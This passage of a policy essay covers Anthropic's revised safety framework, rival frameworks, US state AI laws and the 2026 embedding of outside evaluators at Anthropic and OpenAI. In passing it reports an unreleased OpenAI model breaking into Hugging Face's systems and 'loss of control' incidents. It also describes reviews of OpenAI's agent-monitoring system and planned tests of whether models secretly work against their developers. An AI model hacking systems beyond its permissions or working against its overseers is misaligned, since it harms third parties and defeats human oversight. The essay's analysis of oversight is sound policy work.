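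Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is credible, partly because it is unflattering to his employer. But Anthropic could have removed the pressure without removing the penalty, by asking someone outside the company to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental and that few suitable reviewers are free of ties to the company. His argument about rivals is harder to assess, since it depends on how other companies and governments would react to something that hadn't happened.

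### The reaction

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying it. Keeping the promise would have meant either falling behind or using the exception, and using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that each release added little risk. They thought it better for Anthropic to drop a promise it was unlikely to keep and explain why.

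Williams and Freund particularly liked the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They welcomed Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own work. Williams and Freund added that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks and offer nothing in return.

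Others were much harsher. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

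Anthropic's reputation suffered when it loosened its rules, as one would expect if a public promise makes failure embarrassing. But OpenAI had loosened its own rules ten months earlier. If the company that promised most also gets the most blame for retreating, other companies may decide it is safer to promise less.

### What rivals did afterwards

Since Anthropic weakened its framework, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published nothing that clearly shows them weakening theirs in response. OpenAI and xAI made the biggest changes to their rules in 2025, and Google DeepMind adopted the vaguer wording in its third version that same year. Anthropic's revision came later, so it can't have caused those changes.

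Google DeepMind updated its framework on 17 April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic, and mostly tightened it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, describes two main changes. The company now assesses some risks earlier, when the possible harm is significant but not yet severe. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals. But the company didn't adopt Risk Reports like Anthropic's, and it remained vague about who could block a release.

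In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

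Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause doesn't refute him, because it lasted only two weeks and the break-in may have mattered more than the framework. But part of the response followed from an if-then commitment in OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development for a model at the critical level. Once the company decided that Astra might have reached that level, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools, not only during training and tests. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the models it watched.

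In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the company's first. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both accounts are the company's own. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its conduct in one summer may be a poor guide to what it will promise next.

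### What the laws require

Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they test whether a model has reached them. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days.

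New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

The EU's code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they can't describe only the dangers they have already dealt with.

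Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which resembles the other two state laws but also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The laws also changed how companies write their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal compliance, while Google DeepMind kept everything in one framework. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document in May and said that its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond the law. Having separate documents makes it easier for a company to be ambitious in the voluntary one, but a regulator may find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only there.

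Karnofsky concludes from this history that regulators will much more readily require practices that AI companies already follow than ones that none of them has adopted. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry down.

The requirement to publish a framework fits his lesson well. Several companies had published one a year or more before any of these laws took effect, so legislators could see that it was possible and roughly what it involved. Thresholds fit too, since nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had them.

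Almost as many frameworks, eight, had conditions for halting development, yet Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring a pause in defined circumstances. The EU code comes closer than he suggests, because signatories agree to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria. Many companies had promised to pause, but that was apparently not enough to get a pause requirement into American law. When those laws passed, no company had shown what it would lose by keeping that promise.

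The same pattern has a simpler possible explanation. Publishing a policy is much less of a burden for a company than pausing, so legislators may have chosen the measures that companies would resist least, whether or not anyone had tried them. Separating the two explanations would take a fairly easy measure that few companies had adopted, and the Illinois audit comes close. Anthropic already had an outside party check each year whether it had followed its main procedures, but most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored didn't provide even for an internal audit. Illinois still required an independent one, which suggests that a champion doesn't always need a whole industry to adopt a measure first, and that one working example and a modest burden may be enough.

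## Getting a new AI practice adopted, with outside evaluators as the example

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company continuously, with much the same access as its employees, whereas the audits that Illinois will require happen once a year. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised such evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly matched the promise for OpenAI. Both companies have since let evaluators in, though on different terms. Several rivals have praised the idea or signed a weaker commitment, so the practice could still spread or stall.

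### What the companies promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

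The evaluators were the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI development. He argued that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. The second step was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. He put the evaluators first because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too.

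Earlier evaluators had seen much less. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access an audit would need.

OpenAI had started testing a closer arrangement before Amodei's essay appeared. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. Both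 companies were therefore already moving in this direction, although Altman's quick reply looks like imitation.

### What has begun

Anthropic announced its first embedded team of outside evaluators on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more than SecureBio and publish without approval. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so bargaining and bad publicity may have influenced METR's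 terms.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

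The most complete published terms are those for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI. The table combines accounts from CNA, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
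| Duration | Permanent, according to Amodei's promise | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed questions, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons |
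| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The blogger welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right, at least for Apollo. Its access ends after four months and OpenAI chooses whom it can talk to, limits an employee would not normally face. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Still, Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, which METR and Redwood could not do after their summer visit. If OpenAI keeps improving the terms at that rate, the pilot may become what Altman described.

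### A first test of what evaluators can publish

METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic on 5 November, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR spent about 11 weeks working with internal data and also interviewed staff. During that period, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

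Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion but redacted much of the evidence, which kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

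His argument is plausible, but nobody outside can judge it without seeing the details. McCandlish also said that this review was separate from the embedded team's work, so it doesn't show how the new arrangement will perform. But it suggests that redactions are likely to cause problems, because an embedded team will see more secrets than a visiting one, which gives the company more to redact.

### Where the other developers stand

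On 29 September, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

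The accord commits each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls work. It does not mention giving evaluators a desk in the office or a right to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. A company could probably comply by hiring a consultant for a few weeks. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators but, as the blogger noticed, did not cite Altman's promise. The accord's weaker commitment may therefore be replacing Altman's stronger one.

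Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay. But Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should take responsibility for its own products.

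Zuckerberg's objection does not seem to extend to outside testing. In 2026 Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its report. Google and Meta have therefore already tried outside evaluation on a small scale, much as Iowa's farmers planted a single acre.

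### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a joint body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to open it in late 2026 or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

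李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the most detail. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. They did not expect it to cover Meta or developers of open models at first, and some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to those developers.

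The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and FINRA can fine or expel them. An AI company could decline to join the new authority, as chemical companies could decline to join Responsible Care. The authority could also end up too close to the evaluators it accredits. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the planners had not approached everyone on it.

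### Competition law

Amodei described some kinds of coordination on the pace of AI as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell or to delay new products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. A pact among AI companies to train more slowly could look like such an agreement, even if their motive was safety. The accord is voluntary and not a law, so signing it is unlikely to protect them.

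Shared safety standards are less risky if they cover only safety and any company can meet them. But companies that discuss when each of them will adopt a safety practice could face an accusation like the one SawStop made against the other saw makers.

Embedded evaluators mostly avoid the problem, because a company can invite them in without asking its rivals. That is a good reason for a champion to start with them. But METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it must not carry plans from one to the other. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic also says it withholds model architecture because of the risk of leaks to other clients.

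### What the first trial should measure

The simplest measure is the number of problems the evaluators find that the company didn't know about. Before the evaluators report, the company's own risk team should write down every problem it has already found and give the list to someone outside the company. Otherwise, staff can honestly but wrongly remember that they knew about the problems all along.

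A trial should also estimate what the evaluators missed. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Two teams could test his claim by examining the same training run separately. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 10 are probably about half of all the problems, or about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about four. This estimate will be too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find. OpenAI has four evaluators and could try this by giving two of them the same task.

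The company should also record the drawbacks, including staff hours, days of delay and any leaks. Rivals will ask about these first, and honest figures may reassure them more than a promise that the drawbacks are small.

### An illustrative estimate of costs and gains

This example uses invented annual figures for an AI company with four rivals. Outside evaluators have a 1 percent chance of leaking secrets worth $1 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million. They also reduce the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point. Such an accident would cost the company $4 billion, so the expected saving is $20 million.

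| | No rival has adopted | Two have | All four have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time, space and computing | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss from leaks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sales lost to rivals through delay | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | **55** | **35** | **20** |
| Fewer accidents | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra appeal to customers and recruits | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total gain** | **35** | **30** | **25** |
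| **Net result** | **−20** | **−5** | **+5** |

Running costs fall after the first adopter because later ones can copy its contracts and security rules. The company also loses less from delay as rivals adopt, because evaluators slow them down too. But having evaluators adds less to its appeal when others have them. On these figures, the company would break even once three rivals had adopted, so its threshold in the threshold model is three. If every company had the same threshold, none would adopt first.

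Suppose that an accident at any rival would cost this company $1 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. Each rival that adopts then saves the company another $5 million a year, whether or not the company adopts too. If all five companies adopt, each is $25 million better off than if none does. But the first to adopt alone loses $20 million, so either one company has to go first for other reasons or a law has to require all five to adopt together.

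The result is sensitive to the risk of leaks. If the chance of a leak were 2 percent instead of 1, the company would lose $5 million by adopting, even after all its rivals had. CNA reports that AI companies do worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. A champion may therefore achieve more by developing good rules on evaluators' devices, conflicts of interest and later employment than by arguing again for the importance of safety.

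### Whom to approach next, and with which argument

Google DeepMind is the best next target. Hassabis has already backed the idea in public, and Google has worked with METR. If it adopted embedded evaluators, all three companies planning the standards authority would have them, and the authority could more easily require them. Hassabis proposed a standards body of this kind in July, so status and pride should both help the champion.

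Meta needs a different approach. Since Zuckerberg wants each company to be responsible for its own products, a champion can present embedded evaluators as a way for Meta to show that it takes this responsibility. Meta could choose its own evaluators and its own name for the programme without joining anything. Legal deadlines may also help, as they seem to have with Meta's safety framework.

Poor safety grades have had little visible effect on xAI, so commercial pressure is more promising. A business that plans to give an AI agent access to its systems could ask every supplier for an outside evaluator's report. Microsoft and Amazon are especially well placed to ask because they sell other developers' models as well as their own. They could make such reports a condition of selling the most capable models, whether or not they let evaluators in themselves.

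The main argument for OpenAI is that it should keep the promise it has made. The company also has a legal motive, since California sued it in November over incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. A favourable report from the evaluators would help its defence, though its lawyers may worry that an unfavourable one would help the state. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic for researchers, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again argues that recruits influence what rivals adopt. Candidates could ask both companies how many evaluators they have and what those evaluators can't see.

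Small developers would find it hard to support a permanent team of evaluators. Six evaluators are a minor burden for a company with 3,000 employees, but at a company with 60, they would equal a tenth of the workforce. A narrow review of one risk, like SecureBio's work at Anthropic, would suit a small developer better until its models become more dangerous.

### What to publish

The contract may be the most useful thing to publish, because a rival could start from the terms Anthropic and METR had to negotiate on what evaluators can see, what the company can redact and who settles disagreements. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose limits on access. Some of the groundwork already exists in AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and openness mentioned in METR's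 *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

Evaluators should also publish how many of their requests the company refused or delayed, and describe each serious finding and what the company did about it. The details of some weaknesses have to stay secret until the company fixes them, but evaluators can usually publish the number of weaknesses and how long the fixes took.

### When to seek a law

Amodei now wants embedded evaluators written into law. His November essay lists them among five elements of a possible federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes later passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. Anthropic has an interest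 in making its rivals bear the same cost, as did the Michigan egg farmers who had already converted their barns, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The blogger supports the proposal but doubts that a law could stop a company from treating it as a formality. It also matters who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI currently pick their own, and may not invite back one who displeases them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and three colleagues in 2013, some factories chose and paid their pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported that a plant met the limit when it didn't. The assigned auditors did so far less often, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

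A law could copy that design by having developers pay into a fund and letting a public body assign evaluators from an approved list. But pollution is easier to measure than alignment, and few people are qualified to evaluate the most capable models, so random assignment would be difficult at first. Legislators could begin with the central fund and a ban on companies blocking publication.

Annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, and the auditors will need terms of access, so that year is a natural deadline. If two or three companies have run embedded teams for a full year by then, lawmakers will know roughly what the practice costs and which terms matter. Since a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, it would be sensible to pass a law covering the few largest developers in 2027 or 2028 and revise it later.

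### Signs that the practice is failing

The first sign would probably be shrinking access. A company can keep its evaluators and still move important discussions to meetings they don't attend, or take three weeks to answer a request. It may also let a pilot lapse without replacing it. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will be over in 2027, and a renewal with fewer restrictions would be good evidence that Altman meant what he said.

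An evaluator's dependence on the companies it assesses is harder to see. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million, so no company can threaten its budget. But METR acknowledges that companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. An evaluator who fears losing access may soften a report without being asked. Outsiders have reason to worry if evaluators never object to a redaction, if they regularly go on to work for the companies they assessed, or if a company replaces a team that criticised it with a friendlier one.

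The most serious warning sign would be a series of findings that change nothing. After the summer visit, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators should be able to return after three months and try the same attacks again. It would also help to know whether they have ever delayed a training run or a release. If an embedded team cannot name one decision it changed in two years at a company, either the company is unusually safe or it is ignoring the team.
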